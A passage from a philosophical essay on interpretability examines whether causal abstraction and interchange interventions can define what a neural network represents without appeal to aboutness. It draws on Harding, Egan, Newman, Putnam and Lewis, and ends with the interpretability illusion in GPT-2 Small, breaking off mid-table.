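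The two experiments also differed in what the matched blocks contained. Geiger and colleagues tested whether the block for "first pair same" stored the identity of the first object, leaving later layers to work out the comparison. They searched inside the block for a smaller one that carried the object's identity, and IIA stayed near 0.50. The trained network had apparently computed the relation and discarded the objects' identities. In BERT, they had found a block that matched the variable "the first word entails the second", as "dog" entails "mammal", with an IIA of 1.00. But a search inside that block found the identities of the two words stored separately, with an IIA of up to 0.98.

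## Defining representation as alignment with a causal model

After a search like the one on the equality network, researchers tend to say that the matched block *represents* whether the first pair are the same. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard define what it takes for a system to implement a whole algorithm. If we apply their account to one variable at a time, we get a definition of representation:

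> A part $P$ of a network's activation space represents $X$ in a task $D$ if some high-level model with a variable $X$ is an abstraction of the network on the inputs in $D$, under an allowed alignment map that matches $X$ to $P$.

In symbols, with $L$ for the network, $\mathcal{C}$ for the class of allowed maps and $\Pi_X$ for the block that matches $X$:

$$P\text{ represents }X\text{ in }D\iff\exists H\ \exists\varphi\in\mathcal{C}:\ H\text{ is a constructive abstraction of }\varphi(L)\text{ on }D,\text{ and }\Pi_X=P.$$

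For the trained equality network, $D$ is the set of inputs made of two pairs of objects, $H$ is the equality circuit, $\varphi$ is the learned rotation, and $P$ is the block of rotated coordinates that matches $B_1$. In the definition, $X$ is only a variable that one function computes and other functions depend on, with no mention of meaning.

### What the definition leaves open

The definition requires "some" high-level model, which a researcher has to propose. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes the high-level variables as "the concepts we wish to reason with". In its method, an investigator first declares which answers the variable is about. For the carry in an addition problem, these are the sum with the carry and the sum without it.

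The researcher also chooses the task. Under the definition in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama models add, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the interchange test succeeds for every pair of inputs in the dataset. A narrow dataset can make the test too easy to pass. If the objects in the second pair always match, then $B_2$ is always 1 and the final answer always equals $B_1$, so any part of the network that carries the final answer will pass the test for $B_1$.

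The class $\mathcal{C}$ is harder to choose. *Parasite Features* (2026) notes that matching variables directly to neurons may be too restrictive, and allowing every invertible function is the opposite extreme. Linear maps are the usual compromise. They have some empirical support, since Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But they also cite small recurrent networks that do, which were trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, the direction of the activations encodes the symbol and their magnitude encodes its position in the sequence. So linearity may be a property of some networks rather than a requirement for representation.

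Another option they mention is to allow only "meaningful operations on suitable representational vehicles". That might give sensible results, but it would make a definition of "represents" circular, because someone would already have to know what represents what to choose the allowed maps.

A researcher must also decide how accurate an alignment has to be to count as representation. In the trained equality network, the best alignment with two dimensions per variable had an IIA of 0.97. The two dimensions aligned with $B_1$ therefore represent it if the threshold is 0.95, but not if it is 0.99.

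The definition also doesn't pick out a unique part of the network. Suppose the first hidden layer of the hand-built network had a spare unit that copied $x_1$ but didn't connect to anything later. Both $\{h_1,h_2\}$ and the larger block that includes the spare unit would match $B_1$. A rule that $P$ must be as small as possible would exclude the spare unit. Harding proposes a similar rule for probes, which excludes a probe if a smaller one of the same kind does at least as well.

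Some of these choices are harmless if researchers state them. For example, anyone can check the claim that "this block represents $B_1$ on these inputs, under rotations, with an IIA of at least 0.95." The choices of $H$ and $\mathcal{C}$ are more worrying because they can change what the network counts as representing, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one choice to another.

### Harding's three criteria

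*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, which Harding first released in June 2023, starts instead from three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and looks for experiments that could test them. The conditions, mentioned earlier, are information about a property $Z$, use of that information in the task, and the possibility of misrepresenting $Z$.

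Harding intends these as building blocks that rival theories of representation can develop in their own ways, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. However, Harding allows that practitioners could treat them as a rough definition in many experiments.

Information is the easiest to test, by training a probe and checking whether it predicts $Z$ on new examples. The test for use is an intervention Harding calls "ablate", which makes every plausible probe for $Z$ less certain while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. If the output then gets worse in the way one would expect, the system was using the information. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it was using information about the subject's number, ablating that information should make the two about equally likely. If the model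 switched to "was" 99% of the time, its performance would also be worse, but that wouldn't be evidence that it had been using information about number.

The test for misrepresentation, "correct", changes the activations to move the probes' predictions towards the true label. In Harding's example, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If changing the activations so that the probes predict "noun" makes BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the suspicion was right. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reverses this test. It patches in activations from another input and checks whether the model becomes more likely to wrongly treat the original input as having the property.

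Geiger, Harding and Icard apply the criteria to $B_2$, the variable for the second comparison in the equality circuit. Suppose the second pair of objects are faces, and $A_3$ and $A_4$ are 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. Normally, $B_2$ is 1 exactly when the two faces have the same expression, so it bears information about whether the expressions match. The circuit also uses this information, because $C$ would be right only half the time if we replaced $B_2$ with a coin flip. And $B_2$ can apparently misrepresent the faces. On the input (0,0,1,1), both faces are smiling, $B_2$ is 1, and the correct answer is $C=1$. If we set $B_2$ to 0, the value that normally goes with different expressions, $C$ becomes 0.

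The same holds for the hand-built network. On the input (0,0,1,1), $h_3$ and $h_4$ are both 0. Setting $h_3$ to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.01, which translates to $C=0$. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that $h_3$ and $h_4$ together represent sameness of expression, provided the network's inputs and output already have contents.

Alignment with a causal model guarantees Harding's first criterion when the match is exact, because the map from the block to the values of $X$ is a decoder, but it doesn't guarantee the second. Suppose we add to the equality circuit a variable $X=A_1$ on which nothing else depends, and align it with the spare unit that copies $x_1$. Swapping $X$ never changes the circuit's output, and swapping the spare unit never changes the network's, so every interchange test succeeds. The definition would then count the unit as representing $X$, although the network doesn't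 use the unit. Baker and colleagues describe the corresponding case in a brain, where one area holds information in a convenient format but can't pass it on, and they doubt that this is enough for a representation. To exclude such cases, the definition must also require that changing $X$ changes the output of $H$ on at least some inputs in the task.

With that condition added, alignment requires more than information and use. Harding's tests examine one property at a time and do not require the network to implement an algorithm. Under the definition, $P$ represents $B_2$ only if it combines with the block for $B_1$ exactly as the circuit specifies. There is disagreement about whether alignment also satisfies the misrepresentation criterion and whether it needs to.

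### Blocks, directions and operations

Harding takes the whole pattern of activations across a task as the vehicle because a single list of activations carries no information by itself. Similarly, you can't learn anything from a single message unless you know what other messages the sender could have sent and how to decode them. The definition picks out a narrower vehicle, and the kind of vehicle depends on which alignment maps the definition allows.

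If the alignment allows no re-description of the neurons, the vehicle is a group of neurons, such as $\{h_3,h_4\}$. If it allows rotations, the vehicle is a direction or a small set of directions in activation space. *Arithmetic in the Wild* describes what DAS finds in this way, as a low-dimensional subspace in which swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. Each value of the variable then corresponds to a region of that subspace. This vehicle is still fairly concrete, because one can run the network on an input, see which region its activations fall in, and read off the value.

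More permissive maps allow the vehicle of a representation to be an operation on the circuit. In the second equality circuit from the discussion of alignment maps, $D_1$ compares the first pair, but $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from the four inputs. Nothing depends on $D_1$, so setting it to 0 leaves the answer unchanged. To get the effect of setting $B_1$ to 0, we need to fix $D_1$ at 0 *and* replace the function for $D_2$ with one that checks whether the last two inputs differ. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that no set of points in the circuit's state space can be the vehicle here, and that an operation on the circuit carries the content "the first two are the same". They still think that the circuit in one sense represents sameness when the first two inputs match, because the operation that sets $B_1$ to 1 then leaves its behaviour unchanged, while the one that sets $B_1$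 to 0 changes it.

This stretches the idea of a vehicle a long way. The re-description counts replacing a function as changing a variable's value, which turns a variable with no effects into one that determines the answer. An operation also gives less information than a state. *PLOT* (2026), which introduces a method for locating variables, uses "handles" that specify which sites in a network to modify and how. It notes that a handle "specifies an intervention rather than a map" from neural values to abstract ones. Someone with only a handle for subject number can switch a model from "is" to "are", but to explain an error they also need to know which value the model had before they intervened.

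Another doubt is whether contents have separate vehicles. In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Burnston argues against a view that he calls algorithmic homuncularism and attributes to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, among others. On this view, each content in an algorithm has its own part of the brain, and the causal relations between these parts mirror the steps of the algorithm.

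Burnston's main case is an experiment by Mante and colleagues. Monkeys saw a field of moving coloured dots, and a cue indicated whether to respond to the main direction of motion or the main colour. Most recorded cells in the prefrontal cortex responded to some mixture of motion, colour, cue and eventual choice. The researchers could separate these four factors only as patterns across the whole population. When they trained an artificial network on the same task, its path through state space depended on the cue. When the cue was for colour, a brief pulse of motion pushed the network off its path, but it returned to the same place. A pulse of colour moved it along the path towards a choice.

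Shea reads this system as having one vehicle for the cue and another that varies in both motion and colour. Burnston thinks we could just as well count three vehicles, or only one, because nothing in the system favours any of these divisions. He also finds no separate stages in time, because the population's position on all four dimensions is defined throughout the trial.

Part of this argument depends on the method of analysis. Mante and colleagues used principal components analysis, which would describe the recordings by a few patterns of joint activity across all the cells even if the population had separable parts. The mixed responses of individual cells are better evidence, but they don't count against the definition, which requires separate coordinates, not separate cells. Both units in the rotated network for logical "and" also responded to a mixture of inputs, and turning the axes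 by 20 degrees separated the inputs.

Burnston's point about stages is a bigger problem. Constructive abstraction requires the causal relations between the blocks to match those in $H$, but a population that moves gradually towards a choice may not match any model in which one step finishes before the next begins. A researcher can write a causal model with a separate variable for each moment, but it may not resemble the simple algorithm they wanted to find.

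Burnston keeps the notion of representation. He proposes that a system has distinct vehicles for several contents if variation in each content has a distinct effect on the system's dynamics and those effects together accomplish the task. This requires less than alignment does, because the system doesn't have to match an algorithm. He also suggests that the same vehicles may be compatible with several algorithms, with no fact about which is right. If so, the experiments could show which patterns affect the system without showing which variable in which model they match.

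### General accounts and causal roles

Cameron Yetman's *Representation in large language models* aims to define representation in a way that doesn't depend on a task. An internal state represents a feature if four conditions hold: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it persists under small changes in circumstances. Yetman claims that the four conditions are jointly sufficient but leaves open whether each is necessary.

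Harding ties representation to a task, and the objection is that this explains too little. If I have a map of Toronto, it helps explain how I get between any two places in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. But we learn nothing about other tasks from knowing that a state represents something *in this task*. The definition based on alignment has this limitation too.

Geiger, Harding and Icard partly answer the objection. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by using the equality circuit, we expect the child to solve it with shapes and arrows too. A child who fails with arrows had at best a variable for sameness within a limited domain. A researcher can widen $D$ to find out how far the variable extends, but no finite set of inputs covers everything that "the same" applies to.

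The more general account also relies on the word "content", which a non-intentional reconstruction must avoid. On that account, a system exploits the information in a state only if its behaviour depends on the state in a "content-relevant way". Using a map to soak up spilled milk doesn't meet this condition. The distinction is clear enough in practice, but it assumes that we already know the map's content. Causal abstraction can replace the condition with an exact one, that the network's output must change as the high-level model predicts.

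The idea that a state's causal role might replace its meaning is older than interpretability research. Ned Block advocated a version of it for cognitive science in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986). His *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (1997) explains that conceptual role semantics identifies a representation's meaning with its role in an agent's perception, thought and decisions. This role includes the effects a thought would have had if stimuli or other states had been different. Interchange interventions measure such effects, so causal abstraction gives conceptual role semantics a precise and testable notion of role. However, Geiger, Harding and Icard don't commit to the theory, and a replacement for "represents $X$" doesn't need it, since the replacement doesn't have to say what meaning is.

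Roles inside a system may also not be enough to connect it to the world. Harding notes that conceptual role semantics might suffice for linguistic properties of a model's input, such as whether a noun is plural. To cover properties of things outside the text, the theory needs either a second component of meaning that accounts for reference, or roles that extend beyond the model into its surroundings. Block argued that the second option amounts to the first.

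It is unclear whether a definition by causal role keeps content or drops it. The philosopher Stephen Stich proposed a psychology that would classify mental states by their causal roles and do without content. Aydede (1993) argues that this theory has exactly the same structure as one that keeps a "narrow" kind of content, which depends only on what is inside the head, and defines it by causal role. The two theories differ in whether the result is called content. Aydede adds that both face the problem of holism, because if a state's role includes all its connections to other states, no two people ever have states with the same role.

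Causal abstraction eases this problem, because two networks with quite different connections can both match the equality circuit. They share $B_2$ because the circuit omits most of the details that distinguish them, but a researcher chose which details to omit.

### The argument that aboutness is not needed

The case for using the definition as a replacement can be put as an argument with three premises.

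1. Every term in the definition is causal or mathematical.
2. Experiments settle whether the definition holds of a given network.
3. The causal role of a state does all the explanatory work that "represents $X$" was supposed to do.

If all three are true, researchers can still say that a layer represents a subject's number without assuming that anything in the network is about anything.

The first premise seems safe, since the definition mentions only variables, functions, interventions and maps between them. In support of the second, researchers can set every activation in a network and record the effects, so once they have made the choices described above, the only obstacle is the number of tests. The argument for the third is that we can use an alignment to identify which states affect the output, predict what would happen if they changed, and work out how to change them. Egan raises the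 question behind this premise in *How to think about mental content*. Saying that a state carries information because some interpretation function assigns it a content is easy, but we also need to show how that assignment helps to explain anything.

Errors are the main problem for the premise that causal role is enough for explanation. If a network processes a singular subject as it normally processes plural ones, we can describe what it did in terms of its causal structure, but it is not obvious that this structure makes it a mistake.

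The claim that experiments settle what a network represents has two problems. First, if the alignment map is flexible enough, a match might reflect the search for the map more than the network. *Parasite Features* is about one version of this problem, in which causal abstraction succeeds through spurious pathways. Second, even if every match is genuine, several high-level models might match the same network, and the researcher would then have to choose between them.

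The names of the variables give a reason to doubt the premise that every term in the definition is causal or mathematical. The experiments test a variable that has two values and occupies a particular place in a circuit, but researchers report results about facial expressions or plural subjects.

Geiger, Harding and Icard do not defend this argument or claim to have eliminated aboutness. Their account of representation assumes that the inputs and outputs already have contents, with $A_3$ and $A_4$ representing two faces and $C$ representing a yes or a no. The variables between them get their contents from their place in the algorithm, and the matching parts of the network inherit them. They set aside the "thorny and important questions" of how the inputs and outputs came to be about anything.

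## Where the names of the variables get their meaning

The names of the variables do not affect the interchange test, so the IIA is the same whether a researcher calls $B_1$ "first pair same" or "variable 5". If only the name makes the result a claim about matching faces, the definition still contains a semantic term.

### One circuit, several readings

The hand-built equality network receives four numbers. The last two can stand for smiles and frowns, up and down arrows or, in another example from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, dollar and pound signs. A child might pass the test with one set of objects and fail with another, but this network receives only numbers, so a new interpretation changes nothing for the network. The input (0,0,1,1) is the same whether the last two numbers stand for smiles or upward arrows, and each of the 256 swaps of $B_1$ gives the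 same result under either interpretation.

The readings needn't involve equality either. Two binary digits are equal if and only if they contain an even number of 1s (none or two). So $B_1$ also computes whether the first pair contains an even number of 1s, and $C$ computes whether all four digits do. Engineers call this a parity check and use it to detect errors in transmitted data.

We can even replace "same" with "different". Let

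$$B_1'=1-B_1=[A_1\neq A_2],\qquad B_2'=1-B_2=[A_3\neq A_4].$$

The rule for the output stays as it was, because

$$[B_1'=B_2']=[1-B_1=1-B_2]=[B_1=B_2]=C.$$

A swap copies whatever value the source has, so every swap of $B_1'$ gives the same output as the corresponding swap of $B_1$. On the network's side, only the map from activations to values changes, from $[h_1=h_2]$ to $[h_1\neq h_2]$.

So far, we have only changed which number we write next to the activations (0,0), which still go with a matching pair. The words can also change while the numbers stay the same. Suppose all four objects are faces, and 1 stands for a smile in the first and third positions but for a frown in the second and fourth. Then $A_1=A_2$ exactly when the first two expressions differ, so $B_1=1$ now goes with "different". The final answer is still right on every input, since $C$ is 1 when both pairs match or both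 differ. Someone who knew that the network solved the task perfectly, and had the results of every swap, still couldn't tell whether (0,0) meant "same" or "different".

| Reading | $A_i=1$ | $B_1=1$ | $C=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | smile | same expression | both pairs show the same relation |
| Arrows | up | same direction | both pairs show the same relation |
| Faces, reversed coding in positions 2 and 4 | smile in positions 1 and 3, frown in 2 and 4 | different expressions | both pairs show the same relation |
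| Parity check | the digit is 1 | even number of 1s in the first pair | even number of 1s in all |

The IIA is 100% in every row.

### Properties that coincide on every input

Someone who knows how the faces become numbers can rule out the reversed coding. A different ambiguity remains. Suppose the test faces come from just two image files, one smiling and one frowning. Two faces then have the same expression exactly when they have the same pixels. Let $P_2$ be a variable for "same pixels", and let $H'$ be the circuit with $P_2$ in place of $B_2$. For every source $s$ in the test set $D$, $B_2(s)=P_2(s)$. Therefore

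$$\text{output of }H_{b,\;B_2\leftarrow B_2(s)}=\text{output of }H'_{b,\;P_2\leftarrow P_2(s)}\quad\text{for all }b,s\in D.$$

So no number of swaps drawn from $D$ can favour one hypothesis over the other. DAS can't either, because its training examples are the same under both hypotheses, so it learns the same rotation from a given starting point.

The remedy is to add inputs that have one property but not the other, such as two smiles by different artists. For those, $B_2$ is 1 and $P_2$ is 0, so the two circuits predict different outputs for some swaps. The parity reading can be tested in the same way, because the hand-built network also accepts numbers other than 0 and 1. On the input (0,2,1,1), each pair contains an even number of 1s, so a parity check should give $C=1$. The network outputs 0.02, which translates to $C=0$. This is the correct answer if the network is comparing objects,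 since the first pair differ and the second match.

Wider testing of this kind has worked on language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite research by Huang and colleagues on variants of familiar tasks, such as judging whether a price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira lies between two bounds. Finding the causal variables inside a model helped to predict how it would behave on such variants. If a variable keeps its role when the currency changes, "the number after the dollar sign is high enough" is a poor description of it, and a description in terms of amounts is better.

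But each new test set has its own coincidences between properties, and some properties always occur together. Every triangle with three equal sides also has three equal angles, for example, so a researcher who reports only one of these properties has chosen it for some reason other than the results of the swaps.

### What the argument establishes

These cases support an argument against the premise that every term in the definition is causal or mathematical.

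1. An interchange result depends only on which values a block takes on which inputs, and on how those values affect the output. At most, then, it fixes a causal role.
2. More than one content fits the same role.
3. The claim that a block represents whether two faces have the same expression names one of those contents and excludes the others.
4. So the claim draws on something besides the interchange result.

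The first step follows from the formula. Someone could reject the third by insisting that "represents $X$" is only shorthand for a role, but then the words in place of $X$ add nothing and could be removed.

The second step depends on how much we count as part of the role. If the inputs are just numbers, the rival contents are as different as faces and currency signs. But a language model's inputs are text, and anyone can check that a prompt contains the letters k-e-y-s. This leaves much less room for reinterpretation when the supposed content is about the text itself, such as whether it contains a plural noun, but it doesn't help when the content is about actual keys. The argument is therefore stronger against claims that a model represents facts about the world than against claims that it represents facts about its prompt, although the problem of coinciding properties affects both.

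There could still be a fact about what the block represents, since the conclusion is only that the swaps are not enough to establish it.

### Newman's objection and Putnam's permutations

Philosophers had a similar argument in the 1920s about physics. Bertrand Russell held in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the world beyond our experience. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that two members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, a group of people has the same structure as a diagram with a dot for each person and a line joining the dots of any two people who know each other.

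Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that this knowledge would be almost empty. Any collection of the right number of things has some relation with the structure we want, because a list of pairs is enough to define a relation. Saying that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure therefore says only how many things there are. Excluding relations that are mere lists does not help. In Newman's example, the required relation links one object, $a$, to each of three others, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is a genuine, though trivial, relation that does exactly this.

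The same holds for the names. Without its labels, the equality circuit is a structure that faces, arrows and binary digits all fit. The claim that *some* reading of the inputs makes $B_1$ mean "same" has very little content, because another reading makes it mean "different".

The parallel fails for the causal claims. A researcher who reports an alignment claims that a specific relation, causal dependence, holds between the blocks. This claim can be false, as it was when we matched $B_1$ to $h_1$ alone. Newman's own solution was similar. He concluded that Russell had to admit at least one relation that we know directly, something like causal proximity. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* argues that Russell could already answer the objection because he held that we perceive some relations. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, goes further and denies that Newman showed structural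 claims to be uninformative.

Newman's objection therefore doesn't make interchange results trivial, at least if the alignment maps are restricted. (Hilary Putnam's argument that almost any physical system implements almost any computation depends on unrestricted maps.) But interchange experiments test how activations affect other activations and outputs. They don't test a relation between a block and smiling faces, so Newman's objection still applies to the content.

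Putnam also gave a version of the problem for language, which PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* summarises. Given a permutation that pairs every object in the world with another, we can reinterpret each word so that it applies to the partners of the things it used to apply to. "Cat" might then apply to cherries. If we reinterpret all the words together, every true sentence stays true, so the truth of our sentences can't be what makes "cat" refer to cats. Putnam used the argument to attack metaphysical realism, according to which even a theory that fits all possible evidence might be false. He didn't believe that reference was really so indeterminate.

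The reversed coding of the faces is a small permutation of this kind. It exchanges smiles and frowns in two positions, changes the meaning of $B_1$ to match, and keeps every answer correct. However, Putnam reinterprets the whole language at once, which leaves no words to state the correct interpretation, whereas a researcher can speak ordinary English and look at the camera that feeds the network. If the camera sends 1 for a smile in every position, the reversed coding is false for that set-up. But this is a fact about how the camera is connected to faces, and swaps inside the network don't test that connection.

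Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, explains how far roles can determine what names refer to. A detective says that someone did this, that and the other, and calls him Jack the Ripper. If the detective's other words already refer to things, the new name refers to whoever fits the description. Several names can also be introduced together, as when the detective suspects a couple and names them Jack and Jill. The variables $B_1$ and $B_2$ are like Jack and Jill, and the inputs and outputs are like the older words. But Lewis asks how the older words got their reference. Putnam's paradox is that if we try to introduce the entire vocabulary in this way, almost any world will contain things the words can refer to that make the theory true.

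Lewis concludes that something else must constrain reference. Putnam's reply to every proposal of this kind was that a statement of the constraint is just more theory, and we can reinterpret its words along with the rest. Lewis answers that an interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, not just make a statement of it true. Suppose a researcher adds a variable before $A_3$ in the equality circuit and labels it "face". The researcher can permute that label along with the others, but if light from a face causes the value of $A_3$, relabelling can't change that.

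Causes are only one candidate for what gives the names their meaning, and Lewis prefers the idea that some things are more eligible to be referred to than others, because objective similarities and differences in nature set them apart. That would count against the reversed coding, which groups smiles in some positions with frowns in others. It helps less with the two image files, since a pattern of pixels may well be more natural than an expression.

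### Content from the inputs and outputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard use the local half of Lewis's method. They assume that the inputs and outputs have contents, and $B_2$ gets its content from its place between them. Demopoulos and Friedman offer a neutral reading of Russell on which his theory has the same form, because it explains the reference of one family of predicates in terms of the reference of another.

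Once we know that $A_3$ and $A_4$ stand for the expressions of two faces, it is natural to call a variable that is 1 when they agree "same expression", and we can rule out the readings about arrows and parity. But this explanation still relies on the aboutness of the inputs, and any ambiguity in what they stand for carries over. If the inputs could equally well stand for expressions or for patterns of pixels, then so could everything that gets its content from them.

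A language model's edge consists of words, and "keys" refers to keys because of English speakers. Putnam (1981), in *Reason, truth and history*, argues that resemblance is neither sufficient nor necessary for representation. A line that happens to resemble Winston Churchill isn't thereby a picture of him, and his printed name represents him without looking like him. Likewise, a circuit doesn't represent a task just because it resembles the task's structure. Müller describes symbols as having a three-place relation to the world, in which one thing represents another *for* a person or group. If a model's inputs have only this kind of content, then the content its inner variables get from them is also derived.

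### Content from training and use

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) look for content outside the system and in its past. In their central example, an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram with about 150,000 weighted connections, which doesn't answer her question. She then picks out a neuron whose output is 13,483 and asks what that means, and the bank replies that it doesn't mean anything by itself.

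An interchange test might improve on the bank's reply by showing which variable, if any, the neuron helps to carry, but it wouldn't explain why that variable is about Lucie's finances. The bank explains this by describing how the network was trained. Programmers took millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor, and adjusted the weights until the network's scores came close to the assessors'. With other training data, the same program could have ended up predicting political affiliation or favourite films.

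Cappelen and Dever build on the philosopher Saul Kripke's account, on which a word refers to something because a causal history links the word's use to it. They argue that existing theories of this type are too closely tied to human beings, and they adapt them to systems like SmartCredit. They are trying to explain aboutness and don't suggest that it can be dropped. On their account, a network's content depends on its causal history, so two networks with identical weights could pass all the same interchange tests and still differ in content, if one learned from credit files and the other got its weights by accident. An investigator's interpretation doesn't determine the content either.

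Part of the explanation also depends on people, because the training scores were about creditworthiness only in the sense that credit assessors meant them to be. Müller raises a similar doubt about thermometers. Unlike the weather rock, a thermometer has the job of representing temperature, but it may have that job only for the people who made it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, want content that doesn't depend on interpreters. They start from Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Anyone who tried to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would only move from one meaningless string to another. A language model that learns from text alone seems to face the same problem, with vectors (lists of numbers) in place of symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things people have meant by "grounding", including links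 to the senses and links to other words. They argue that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, bears on this problem.

The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions. An internal state must have a suitable causal and informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain in a post on the paper how a language model could meet both. People who perceive and act in the world wrote the training text, so the text carries information about the world, much as books can inform readers about quarks and ancient cities they have never seen. Further training for factual accuracy then preserves states that help the model give true answers, and whether those answers are true depends on the world.

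They suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough. A model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the board, because tracking the board improves its predictions. The test on this account is whether training selected the internal states for the information they carry, so a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient.

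If the theory is right, it explains aboutness in terms of causes and history, but whether that explanation is complete is disputed. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved. Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on the post, points out that engineers also tune industrial controllers until they guide a process successfully, and that in both cases a human judges the success. One answer is that a state can survive because of the information it carries, whoever judges the success. But the argument from factual accuracy relies on someone recognising true answers, and people can do that only because the answers already mean something to them.

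A causal theory has to separate the causes that determine a state's content from all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a blow to the head, which might trigger the thought that normally means "dog" without making that thought about blows to the head. An appeal to function can exclude the blow, but with the two image files it can't so easily choose between "same expression" and "same pixels" if the two coincided throughout training, because either would explain equally well why the state survived. Müller counts this among the major difficulties for theories that rely on function.

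Both answers may be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the contents of language models are partly or wholly alien and don't match human concepts. If so, the label "same expression" could be wrong even if every swap succeeds.

### A gloss, or no names at all

Frances Egan keeps everyday contents out of the theory itself. In *How to think about mental content*, she distinguishes a computational theory proper, which specifies the mathematical function a mechanism computes, from a gloss, which describes the mechanism's states in everyday terms. Theorists add the gloss to connect the computation with the ability they set out to explain, and they may need a different gloss for a different purpose.

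This suits causal abstraction quite well. The interchange test would support the mathematical claim that one block computes whether two numbers are equal, and "same expression" would be the gloss. Geiger, Harding and Icard come close to this when they describe the high-level model as a kind of "map" of the ways to control a network, often in terms people find intuitive. Someone who wants to make the network respond as if two faces matched can use the map's label to find the right block.

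Egan's account explicitly makes everyday content depend on the theorist. Two researchers with different purposes can gloss the same block differently without either being mistaken, which the second requirement on a replacement was meant to rule out. Aboutness also remains in the theory proper, since on her view the states still represent the arguments and values of a mathematical function.

The remaining option is to treat the names as reminders and delete them. Researchers would then describe the equality network by stating that a certain block has two classes of values, listing the inputs that produce each, and explaining how a swap changes the output. Every term in that description is causal or mathematical, so the premise holds and the description makes no appeal to aboutness. For pythia-1b, they could similarly say that certain activations are high after "The keys" and low after "The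 key", and that exchanging them turns "are" into "is", without saying that the activations mean anything. They could still make the same predictions and edits. But their description would be about strings of text and what follows them. They couldn't say that the model had registered a fact about some keys, or that it had registered the subject's number rather than another property that goes with it in all the sentences tested.

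## Whether the network uses the variable that the test finds

Researchers who study language models usually allow only linear alignment maps. But even with a linear map, a swap can succeed through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, so the interchange test can find a match for a variable that plays no part in the network's normal computation. This casts doubt on the premise that experiments settle what a network represents.

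Harding's condition that the system uses the information concerns what a network does when nobody interferes with it. When we say that a model continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" because it had registered a plural subject, we are explaining an ordinary run. The mixed runs of an interchange test are good evidence about ordinary runs only if the swap changes a signal that the network was already passing on. Suppose a house has a thermometer that isn't wired to the boiler. Someone could make the heating follow the temperature by reading the thermometer and switching the boiler on and off, but only because that person would be supplying the missing connection.

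### How a swap can create a pathway

If DAS aligns a variable with a single direction, given by a vector $v$ of length 1, the swap is

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_b+\big(v\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,v.$$

The product in brackets measures how far the source and the base differ along $v$, and the swap adds that difference to the base's activations along $v$. But $v$ may mix a direction along which inputs differ with an unrelated direction that affects the output. The swap itself then connects the two, because it turns a difference along the first direction into a change along the second.

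Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They illustrate it with a tiny network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$(h_1,h_2,h_3)=(x,0,x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3=x.$$

The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but is causally disconnected, meaning that no value of it changes the output. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every input. Swapping its value between inputs therefore does nothing, but any other value would change the output. Only $h_3$ does the copying. Now let $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which lies halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, and take 1 as the base and 5 as the source.

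| What the swap replaces | Hidden units after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the direction $v$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| all three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Swapping along $v$ works as well as swapping $h_3$, for any two numbers. Since a rotation of the hidden layer can make $v$ one of the axes, the definition counts $v$ as representing $x$.

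Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier research had traced part of the mechanism. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, a running total to which each component adds its output. The neurons of layer 8 lie between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute very little.

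The researchers used DAS to look for the signal in those neurons and, separately, in the residual stream just after them. They measured, in log-odds, how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% would leave the model with no preference on average.

| What the swap replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| direction in the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
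| the same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
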